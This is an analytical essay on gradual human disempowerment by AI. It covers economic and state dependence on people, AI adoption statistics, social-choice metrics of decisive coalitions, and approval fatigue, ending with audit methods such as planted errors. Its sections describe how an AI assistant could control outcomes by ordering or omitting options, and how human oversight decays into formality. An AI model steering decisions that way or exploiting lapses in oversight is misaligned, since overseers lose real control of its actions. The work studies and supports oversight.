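Human institutions can't keep up with the companies. Banks are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies that leave auditors little to examine. Regulators can't easily bring a case under competition law, because they would have to show that consumers are worse off, and goods have never been so cheap. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everybody agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web of companies for basic needs. Its production eventually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

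In another version, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then face the same competitive pressure as the companies, and either relax their own rules or lose importance. Governments find that they could shut down the web only by fighting a civil war.

The story doesn't explain why companies that produce so much would stop serving anyone, including their owners. Competition explains the high output, but a company can invest as heavily as its rivals and still pay dividends. Shareholders who were running out of food would presumably want their company to grow food.

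Institutions may come to need people less partly because company boards stop meeting to review their software's decisions. A board that reviews these decisions every week will lose deals to one that reviews them once a year, so each board cuts its reviews, even though all of them would prefer to slow down together. The software can follow its board's instructions faithfully throughout, including an instruction to stop asking for approval. This explains well how owners lose the ability to supervise their companies, but it explains extinction much less well, because extinction would also require shareholders and governments to do nothing effective while breathable air runs out.

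### What institutions need from people

The games explain why institutions might delegate decisions to AI, but an institution could delegate many decisions and still serve people well. The main argument that it might stop serving them well comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who make six claims.

1. People influence large systems such as economies and governments, which in turn shape people's lives. These systems mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
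2. People keep the systems serving them explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
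6. If they fail together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends most on the idea of implicit influence, which Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate because we have never seen a society without it. That makes the idea hard to test, and their paper offers historical comparisons but no new data. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the version for a machine-learning conference, is openly a position paper.

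In the economy, people matter as workers and as customers. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and her money comes mainly from her own wages. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and payment for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI did most of the work, companies would pay people much less, and people would have less money to influence what companies make. Wages could rise first. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by Korinek and Suh, wages grow during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. Good wages today therefore don't refute the argument, but an argument that fits both rising and falling wages is harder to check.

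States need taxes, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly obeys without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make states more responsive to their citizens. A government has a reason to build schools if it wants skilled workers, and to extend political rights if it wants a loyal army. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, a government would risk much less by offending its citizens.

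Until recently, culture (beliefs, customs and art) could spread only through people, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them, though some harmful ideologies have lasted for generations. AI systems can now write, choose and pass on material themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of text could then make another company's model behave like Sydney. The episode did little harm, and it doesn't quite show a culture that no longer needs people, because people did the posting and reporting.

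For each system, Kulveit and colleagues describe both relative and absolute disempowerment.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well on investments or state payments, but AI systems make most economic decisions. | AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. |
| State | Elections continue, but politicians ask AI what the law is, what to change and how to write it. | The state pursues its own survival, and citizens can neither understand its laws nor protest effectively. |
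| Culture | Human art flourishes in a small corner of a culture that AI systems mostly produce. | People can't follow most of the culture around them, and some of it exploits their weaknesses. |

People in the middle column have lost influence, but they might be healthier and richer than we are. Reaching the right-hand column takes more than that loss. In the economy, for example, AI-run businesses would have to compete with people for the same land, and the laws that protect people's homes and food supply would have to fail.

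Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between systems can spread harm as easily as they can help a healthy system correct a failing one. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Attempts to help can also move the problem elsewhere. If workers lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. If AI-made propaganda spreads, the state could regulate what people read, but that would give it power over what they think. More direct control over the state could let voters restrain it, but would also give more power to anyone who could sway them.

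The history of tobacco also gives some reason for hope, since many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned most of the advertising. This took decades and relied on doctors, voters and officials whom the tobacco companies couldn't replace.

### Do oil-funded states support the argument?

Kulveit and colleagues' closest real example of a state that needs its people less is the "rentier state", which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. Its government relies less on taxing its citizens and can use the oil money to keep the army and powerful families loyal. Kulveit and colleagues assume that this makes governments less responsive, but political scientists disagree about whether it does.

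In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. But a country might have been a dictatorship before anyone found oil there. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods, and reported in 2011 that growing resource income did not generally make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen answered in 2014 that the damage to democracy began in the 1970s, when many governments took over the oil companies and started keeping the profits. If they are right, AI's effect would depend on who received its profits as well as on how much human work it replaced.

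Norway was a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is. Oil seems more likely to keep autocrats in power than to turn established democracies into autocracies. The comparison with oil therefore gives more reason to fear that AI could strengthen existing dictatorships than that it would undermine elections in established democracies.

AI could also reduce a ruler's need for people more than oil does. An oil-rich ruler still needs soldiers, police and officials, and he usually needs most people to tolerate him. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens free health care and well-paid public jobs, partly to keep their support. Those citizens have little political power but live comfortably, which is a fair example of relative disempowerment. If machines could do the policing, the ruler would have less reason to pay for that support. But no oil state has been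 in that position, so we can't tell from the history of oil states whether the payments would stop.

### Could capital, redistribution or votes replace the need for labour?

Retired people are a problem for the argument. They no longer work, generally pay less tax than they used to, and would not be drafted, yet politicians in most democracies try hard to please them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of Kulveit and colleagues' argument but doubts that taxation is crucial to representation. He recalls Mitt Romney's unwise remarks about the "47%", the Americans who paid no federal income tax but could still vote.

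Pensioners can keep political power after the economy stops needing their work, but they have powerful allies in workers, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. The officials and soldiers who carry out election results are also human. If nobody's work were needed, everyone would be in the pensioners' position, with no workers to take their side. Mowshowitz thinks people's influence ultimately comes from their ability to refuse to work or to rebel, and he expects AI to remove both. A constitution could survive that, especially if the machines that replaced soldiers and officials reliably obeyed the law, but no democracy has been tested this way.

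Ownership is another possible replacement. If people owned the AI systems, they could live on the profits and give the orders. Mowshowitz thinks the economist Tyler Cowen assumes something like this in his response to Kulveit and colleagues. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will let their AI systems act independently because it is more efficient, and that owners who insist on approving everything will lose to those who don't. This resembles the problem with boards that give up their reviews. But he may exaggerate how much control owners lose when they stop approving each decision. Shareholders today approve few of a company's decisions, but they can still replace its managers and sell its assets.

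The larger problem is that ownership protects only people who own something. If wages fell towards zero, people without savings couldn't buy a share of the AI systems that had replaced them. Owners also depend on courts to enforce their property rights, so ownership can't protect them from a state that no longer responds to them.

Redistribution would solve the first of these problems by giving everyone an income or a share of the profits. Kulveit and colleagues accept that it could keep people prosperous but doubt it would keep them in control. Mowshowitz likes the idea of taxing AI income to support people, but he wonders how a tax office would identify such income once most people were acting on AI advice. How much power recipients kept would probably depend on the form of the payment. Someone with a legal right to shares in a fund is harder to threaten than someone who has to ask a minister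 for money every year. But both would still rely on elections and courts to protect their payments.

### How far delegation has gone

The U.S. Census Bureau asks American businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share that had was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the official figures that includes later surveys, gives 17.3% for mid-November 2025, 24.6% for the start of October 2026 and 25.0% for the start of November. The 25% tipping point in the game between partners is unrelated to this figure, because the game's numbers are invented.

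Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the question has changed. In November 2025, the Census Bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions". Before that, it had asked only about producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026). In October 2026, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. That change made little visible difference to the results.

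Large companies are much more likely than small ones to use AI. By October 2026, according to Willison's averages of six surveys, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, estimated that 18% of firms used AI around the start of 2026, or 32% with firms weighted by number of employees. Other surveys give different figures because they cover different people. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI.

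A firm that uses AI to tidy its emails has not handed over any important decisions. In the Census Bureau's working paper, 66% of the firms that used AI used it only to help people with their tasks, and 57% used it in no more than three areas of the business. AI had led to job cuts in 2% of firms. But 45% of the firms using AI used it in strategy and business development, where it could influence large decisions without replacing anyone. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, executives who regularly used AI did not depend on it heavily, since executives' use averaged only an hour and a half a week.

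AI agents are a better sign of delegation, because they can plan and carry out several steps on their own. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among those at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. Agents were most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, but even there only about one respondent in ten reported using them at scale.

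Only 37% of respondents credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as the year before. Yet 80% said that AI had made them personally more productive, and half said that it helped them make better decisions. One explanation is that the gains are real but rivals have matched them, so customers benefit and profits stay the same, which would fit the game between rivals. A simpler explanation is that saving an employee an hour often does little for the company. The executives' answers support the second explanation, since nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment over three years. If so, companies have gained less from using AI, and so faced less pressure to delegate to it, than the argument assumes.

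Both sets of respondents expect AI to have larger effects in future. The executives predicted that over the next three years it would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. In McKinsey's survey, 39% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce in the coming year. But about twice as many respondents had expected cuts the year before as now reported any, so those earlier expectations were premature. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, and Tinkoff and colleagues rely on respondents' own judgements of AI's effects.

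Small businesses may be moving from using AI for writing to using it for decisions. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of 2,473 people who had completed a Goldman Sachs business course. Among those who used AI, the share using it for financial analysis and planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, while the share using it to write marketing material fell from 74% to 65%. Around 74% of the users had no formal policy on staff use. Graduates of a business course are not typical owners. Also, if an owner discusses a plan with an assistant and can judge it herself, the plan is still hers.

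Some governments have gone further in particular cases. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. In 2025, the Scottish Government used Consult, an AI tool from the UK government, to sort more than 2,000 replies to a consultation on cosmetic procedures, and officials checked the themes it found. In the same year, Albania's prime minister announced that an AI system called Diella would become a minister and take over awarding public contracts.

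The cases differ in how much people gave up. The Brazilian councillor chose the aim of his law, but his colleagues unknowingly approved words that no person had written. The Scottish officials could compare the themes with the original replies. The Albanian announcement went furthest, but a prime minister's promise is poor evidence of how a procurement office works in practice. The three cases show that governments are willing to try delegation, but not that it has become normal.

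### The case for slow diffusion

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They separate inventing new methods from developing useful products, and both from the time people and organisations need to change how they work. A new model can reach millions of users overnight, but a ministry still has to rewrite its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

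The main historical example is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for measured productivity. Factory owners who only replaced steam with electricity gained little. The large gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, hired and trained people differently, and gave workers more freedom.

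High-stakes work changes even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Moving faster can be dangerous. The health software company Epic made a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned to use antibiotic prescriptions as one clue, so in the tests it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already found.

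They also warn against measuring AI adoption by counting users. A widely reported survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes some kinds of work cheap, they expect people to move to work it can't yet do, so human labour may stay valuable even if AI eventually does everything people do today.

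The evidence on earnings and jobs fits this view quite well. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan report that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts their case on the labour market, since unemployment is low and employment and pay are growing even in some jobs that looked vulnerable. He disagrees with them about deliberate misuse, and they grant that slow diffusion doesn't protect against it, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. An unplanned loss of control does require organisations to change, so the argument applies fully there.

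But this argument is mainly about speed. Electrification was slow, but it happened, and factories did not go back to steam. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't depend on a sudden jump in what AI can do, so by its reasoning a thirty-year delay would postpone the outcome without changing it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly objects that a technology whose effects arrive gradually at first can still differ from earlier ones. Electric motors replaced muscle and steam, but people still had to decide what the factory should make, and AI could take over those decisions too.

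We can't tell from the Census figures how slow the change will be. The share of American firms using AI rose by about 7 points between November 2025 and October 2026. If it kept rising at that rate, half of all firms would use AI by about the end of 2029, although many would probably use it only for small tasks. McKinsey's figures for agents rose faster than that at large organisations but did not rise at all at small ones.

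Extra time still helps if people use it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point to the many steps between a new capability and its effect on society, each of which gives institutions and governments a chance to intervene. A ministry could decide at any of those steps to keep staff who can buy trains without AI. It might not, because, as in the game between rivals, each ministry would pay the full cost of keeping them while sharing the benefit with everyone else.

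The deepest disagreement is about what people will do once AI is widespread. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, with people and organisations still in charge. Mowshowitz doubts that an overseer can control much if she doesn't understand the decisions and knows that her employer may replace her for slowing them down. Both would describe her job as supervising an AI system, so you can't tell from her job title whether she or the system is making the decisions.

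## Measuring who decides when AI joins the group

Social choice theory is the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. It can describe an institution by specifying which of its members can settle a question. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, use the theory to track how people could lose influence to AI. Other researchers use it to design AI systems. For example, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) applies it to training a model on feedback from people who disagree.

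### Counting the groups that can decide

A decisive coalition is a set of decision-makers who settle the outcome whenever they agree, whatever the others want. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) defines a coalition as decisive for option x over option y if the whole group ranks x above y whenever every member of the coalition does. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

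Suppose a council has five seats and decides by majority. Any group of three or more members is decisive, but a group of four or five would still be decisive if one member left, so only the groups of three are minimal. There are (5 × 4 × 3)/(3 × 2 × 1) = 10 such groups, and each member belongs to 6 of them.

Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal ones have, and who those members are. They also describe three ways AI can reduce human influence: people can lose their place in decisions, AI systems can join the deciding group, or AI systems can control the agenda by shaping which options reach the humans.

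People can lose their places even if no AI system gets a vote. If software prepared the council's papers so well that the government cut the council from five people to three, the number of minimal coalitions would fall from 10 to 3, and their size from three members to two. If only the chair remained, the chair alone would be the one minimal coalition. Every coalition would still be entirely human, so counting only AI members would not reveal the change.

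The next table shows what happens if AI systems replace the five people one at a time.

| AI seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI seats, the three humans can still decide anything without AI votes if they agree. If an AI system replaces one of them, the humans lose that ability and the three AI systems gain it. Other measures barely reflect this change. The number of mixed coalitions stays at 9, and the average number of humans in a minimal coalition falls by 0.6, as it does with every other replacement. The number of all-human coalitions falls most when the first AI system joins, while the human majority is still safe.

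The threshold depends on the voting rule. If the council needed four votes out of five, the humans would lose the ability to decide alone when the second AI system joined. But any two humans could still block a proposal, so the AI systems couldn't decide alone until they held four seats. The value of a veto depends on what happens when a vote fails. If an AI system already runs the trains and a failed vote leaves it in charge, the humans can't use their veto to take back control.

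These counts also leave out how likely each coalition is to form. Suppose the two AI members use the same underlying model and always vote alike, and each of the three humans is equally likely to vote yes or no. The AI members then lose only if all three humans oppose them, so they are on the winning side 7 times out of 8. If all five members voted independently, each would be on the winning side 11 times out of 16. The council has 1 all-human and 9 mixed minimal coalitions in both cases, so counting coalitions can understate the influence of AI systems whose votes are correlated.

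### Choosing the winner without a vote

Controlling the agenda can give an AI system a lot of power even if it has no seat in the group. Suppose three ministers must choose between fast trains (A), cheap trains (B) and repairing the old ones (C). Their rankings, from best to worst, are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each minister's ranking is consistent.

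The ministers vote on two options at a time, and their assistant arranges the order.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The option the assistant holds back until the second vote always wins. An assistant that knew the three rankings could therefore choose any of the three results, even though each vote would be a fair majority decision.

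The ministers could try to protect themselves by looking ahead. In the first row, they can work out that A would lose to C in the second vote, whereas B would beat C. The first vote is then a choice between C and B, so two of the ministers vote for B, which goes on to win. But each order still produces a different winner when everybody looks ahead, so the assistant can still determine the winner by choosing a different order.

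Any two of the three ministers are decisive whichever order the assistant picks, so all three minimal coalitions are human. Metrics calculated from the ministers' votes alone would show no loss of human influence. Detecting that loss would require treating the assistant's choice of order as part of the decision. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms.

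The assistant can exploit the order of votes only if the preferences form a cycle. With three voters and three options there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings, and only 12 of them, or 1 in 18, form a cycle. Cycles are impossible if the ministers judge the options on a single scale, such as price, and each likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that rankings like these three don't fit any such scale. But many public decisions involve several scales, such as price, speed and noise. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that majority rule is then usually unstable, and that a suitable series of votes can lead to almost any outcome. The series might have to be very long, though, and ministers would presumably question so many votes on the same issue.

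The assistant can also change the outcome by leaving an option out, and this doesn't require a cycle. Suppose leasing trains would beat each of the three options in a head-to-head vote. Leasing would then win in any voting order, as long as it's on the list. If the assistant omits it, the assistant can again choose which of the original three wins, unless the ministers think of leasing themselves.

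MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Great Power Shift*, produced with the IT company TCS, recommends AI systems that create, refine and rank the choices put before managers. It reports that organisations do better with these systems than with AI that offers a single best answer. Under its recommendations, executives would decide when staff must follow the system's suggestions and when they may override them, so people would keep some control over the system that sets the agenda. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of the Trump administration, reports that US agencies use AI to sort public comments on proposed rules and to help decide who gets federal grants and contracts. Sorting comments is a modest form of agenda control, because an objection that the software misfiles may never reach the official who could act on it.

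### Arrow's theorem and the end state

The end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. They treat this as the point at which the loss of human influence could become irreversible, and want institutions to monitor how far away it is.

The idea of a decisive coalition comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, as *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) notes. Arrow looked for a procedure that would turn individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting some reasonable conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists five:

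- **Social ordering:** the group's ranking is consistent and never forms a cycle.
- **Unrestricted domain:** the procedure works for any coherent individual rankings.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how its members rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single member whose preferences always prevail.

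Arrow proved that no procedure can meet all five when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters. A procedure that meets the first four has a dictator, which in Moon and Boudreaux's terms means a single minimal coalition with one member.

The proof uses the same cycle as the ministers' vote. By weak Pareto, everybody together is a decisive coalition. Any decisive coalition of two or more people can be split into two parts. Suppose one part ranks the options A-B-C, the other B-C-A, and everyone outside the coalition C-A-B. The whole coalition prefers B to C, so the group must rank B above C. If the group also ranks A above C, the first part has prevailed alone, because everybody else prefers C to A. If it doesn't, consistency requires it to rank B above A, and the second part has prevailed alone. Further steps, using independence, show that a part that can prevail alone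 is decisive for every pair of options. So any decisive coalition of two or more people contains a smaller one, and repeated splitting eventually leaves a single decisive person.

This result doesn't apply to a council that votes by majority, because such a council doesn't meet the condition of social ordering. Its preferences can cycle, as the ministers' did, but it has ten minimal coalitions instead of one. Arrow's theorem concerns which procedures are possible, and it applied to kings and committees long before AI. It is therefore not evidence that institutions tend to move towards the end state over time. At most, it shows why a ministry tired of inconsistent decisions might be tempted to give somebody the last word, and an AI system that never contradicts itself might look like a good candidate.

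The single coalition can have more than one member if the group may leave some options unranked. *Arrovian juntas* analyzes such systems mathematically and gives an example with three voters in which the smallest decisive set has two members. The process could therefore end with a small committee of AI systems, or of people and AI systems, that decides every question its members agree on.

A group with a single minimal coalition could also be a healthy human institution. If the five-person council required unanimity, its only minimal coalition would be all five members, and that coalition would be decisive for every choice. Friends running an allotment might decide this way without having lost anything. So a single minimal coalition is alarming only if it excludes most of the people its decisions affect, or if those people can't change the rule. Boudreaux's reasons for expecting the end state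 to be permanent are also practical. The AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly.

Real institutions rarely meet the conditions behind the single coalition. Consistency is especially doubtful when people and AI share control. *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (2026) gives an example in which a human and an AI system take turns. The human prefers A to B and B to C, while the AI system prefers C to A. If a ministry's official replaces C with B and later B with A, and its AI assistant then replaces A with C, the ministry is back where it started, even though the official and the assistant each acted consistently.

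Independence often fails too. In an election, a minor candidate can change which of the two leading candidates wins, and parties trade support on one bill for support on another. No group in a modern democracy is decisive for every choice either. A central bank, for example, can raise interest rates but can't send anyone to prison. For planetary decision-making to reach the end state, one coalition would have to gain power over markets, states and cultures. Many small firms with one owner are already there, and a single company or ministry could get there far more easily than the whole planet could.

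The metrics are more useful than the end state because they don't depend on Arrow's conditions. Anyone can count a council's minimal coalitions, even if its collective preferences sometimes form a cycle. They can also see that the council's humans have lost the ability to decide on their own long before only one minimal coalition remains.

### When people approve what AI has prepared

A seat on a council doesn't guarantee influence. Suppose all five members are human, so all ten minimal coalitions are entirely human, but each member asks the same assistant how to vote. Each follows its recommendation 90% of the time and votes the other way 10% of the time, independently of the others. The council then overrules the assistant in fewer than 1 decision in 100, because at least three members have to reject the same recommendation. Even if each member rejected 30% of its recommendations, the council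 would overrule it only about 16% of the time.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people keep formal authority after losing effective influence. It represents effective human agency as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), and treats the probability that people keep or regain agency as a separate quantity. This separation is useful because a country that had handed its railways to software for a year might have little influence over them now but still be very likely to regain it. However, both numbers are conceptual shorthand, and the paper gives no procedure for measuring them.

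Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the most detailed recent case that human approval can become a formality. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. An agent produces plans, messages and results faster than a person can read them, and the user has to judge whether each step is safe and correct while pursuing her own goal. She approves one request after another until she stops paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. She is also more likely to agree with a recommendation if she sees it before forming her own view.

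Experienced people take shortcuts too. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on software developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed automated tests. Psychologists have studied this difficulty since at least 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as machines do more, and so are least prepared when a machine fails and they have to take over. Passi and Singh (2026) raised related concerns in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Giving an agent a goal also means letting it decide how to pursue that goal, so its actions can drift away from what the user wanted. They discuss supervising an agent by checking its work afterwards, monitoring it while it works and steering it.

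Another problem could arise if developers train the agents on reviewers' approvals. A tired reviewer approves a confident summary more readily than a complicated one, so training could favour plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop. It is unproven, as is the similar loop for flattering assistants.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people may learn to supervise agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions while a long plan is under way. Another objection is that better explanations from the agent might help. They partly agree, but warn that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust a bad recommendation more. A third is that close supervision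 might no longer be necessary if AI systems become better aligned. They reply that nobody has yet shown that alignment can make it unnecessary.

This is a position paper, and the evidence for its claims varies in strength. The problem of volume seems hard to dispute, because a person can't read faster just because the agent writes more. The evidence that using AI damages a supervisor's thinking is weaker. It relies partly on developers' own accounts of losing concentration, and on an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That study didn't test supervisors, and a change in brain activity during one task doesn't show a lasting loss of ability.

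People can also stay in control without examining every action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines meaningful agency as the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. A minister who signs a thousand routine repair orders unread may still have that ability if she can set the repair budget, investigate complaints and dismiss the contractor. It is more worrying if she also signs decisions about budgets, complaints and contractors unread.

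### What override rates can show

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and whether an AI system has authority over one task or many. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking overrides but report no rates for AI agents, and comparable figures from ministries or firms seem to be missing. The evidence so far explains why people might approve too readily but doesn't show how often they do.

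An override rate would be hard to interpret anyway. The ministers in the invented country went from rejecting one recommendation in three to rejecting one in twenty. They may have stopped checking, or the advice may have improved. A high rate can also mislead. Doctors who see too many automatic warnings about prescriptions may dismiss them without reading them, which would count as frequent overriding although nobody was exercising judgement.

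An auditor could separate these explanations by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. Suppose the auditor slips 20 flawed recommendations into the ministers' papers in the first year and 20 equally flawed ones in the eighth. If the ministers catch 16 both times, they are still checking, and the fall in rejections probably reflects better advice. If they catch 16 the first time and 4 the second, their approval has become largely a formality. The auditor would have to withdraw the flawed recommendations before anyone acted on them.

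Another method is to have ministers record their own choice before they see the assistant's recommendation. If they agreed with the assistant 70% of the time when they chose first, but 95% of the time when they saw its recommendation first, seeing the recommendation would account for roughly 25 percentage points of the agreement. Some of that could be good judgement, because a recommendation may contain a fact that the minister didn't know. Comparing cases where the assistant was right with cases where it was wrong would help to show how much was deference.

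### The records a ministry would need

A ministry can calculate Moon and Boudreaux's metrics for formal decisions from just a list of who may vote on or veto each type of decision and the rule for combining their votes. It needs much more information to find out who has influence in practice.

| Record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Every option considered, and who or what removed it | Whether AI controls the agenda |
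| The order in which people saw or voted on the options | Whether a different order would have changed the result |
| The AI model behind each member or adviser | Whose votes are likely to go wrong together |
| Each person's view before and after the AI recommendation | How far the recommendation changes decisions |
| Time spent on each review, and any further information requested | Whether people examine what they approve |
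| Responses to planted errors | Whether people would catch a bad recommendation |

The first of these records may be the hardest to keep. Software can log an option it ranked fourth and dropped, but not one it never generated. The ministry could ask a separate team to list the options for a sample of decisions, then compare that list with the software's. If the team used the same AI model, it might leave out the same options.

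A firm would also have to decide what counts as one decision. If an AI agent makes 10,000 small purchases while the board approves one annual budget, counting each decision equally would suggest that people decide almost nothing. Weighting decisions by money might suggest the opposite. Neither method is obviously right, since a cheap software purchase could determine which suppliers the firm can use for the next decade.

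Collecting the data creates its own problems. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that recording how long employees look at a document is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge their performance. People also change their behaviour to meet a target. Officials who had to override 10% of recommendations would probably override some good ones to reach that figure.

Moon and Boudreaux say there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. In June 2026, RAND was still developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how new AI models affect human decisions. No ministry or firm appears to have published the coalition metrics for its own decisions. An outsider could calculate the formal version of these metrics for any council with public voting rules, but the result would be the same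 whether or not members read what they approved.

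## Whether people would notice and reverse the shift

A ministry could measure exactly how much influence its officials had lost to AI and still never win it back, because detecting the change is only the first of four requirements. Enough people also have to agree that the change is bad, they have to act together, and they need the skills and means to run things differently.

A slow shift gives people many chances to correct it, but this helps much less if they are losing the ability to correct mistakes. Suppose each of the four links has a 70% chance of holding in any one year, independently of the others. All four hold in 0.7⁴ = 24% of years, and the chance that this happens at least once in ten years is 94%. If each link's chance of holding shrinks by a tenth every year, the ten-year figure drops to 53%, and waiting longer adds almost nothing. These numbers are invented, but other choices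 would give a similar contrast.

### What AI does to the first three links

Detection is harder when the evidence is private. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, that a newspaper's rivals can publicly attack a slanted story, whereas an assistant's answers have no such audience. The night-shift nurse can't compare what her assistant told her about the bus plan with what other passengers heard. But AI also makes some detection easier. With a good assistant, a researcher could go through twenty years of a ministry's train contracts and count how often officials departed from the software's draft, if the ministry had kept the drafts and would release them.

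People who detect the change may still disagree about whether it is bad. Each step had a sensible reason, and a new official treats the amount of delegation she finds on her first day as normal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also worry that assistants with long memories will strengthen whatever users already believe. They accept that an assistant could do the opposite by explaining an opponent's case in terms its user finds persuasive, but they doubt that the market rewards this. Even with perfect information, some people would still disagree, because a passenger whose train is on time may not care who chose it.

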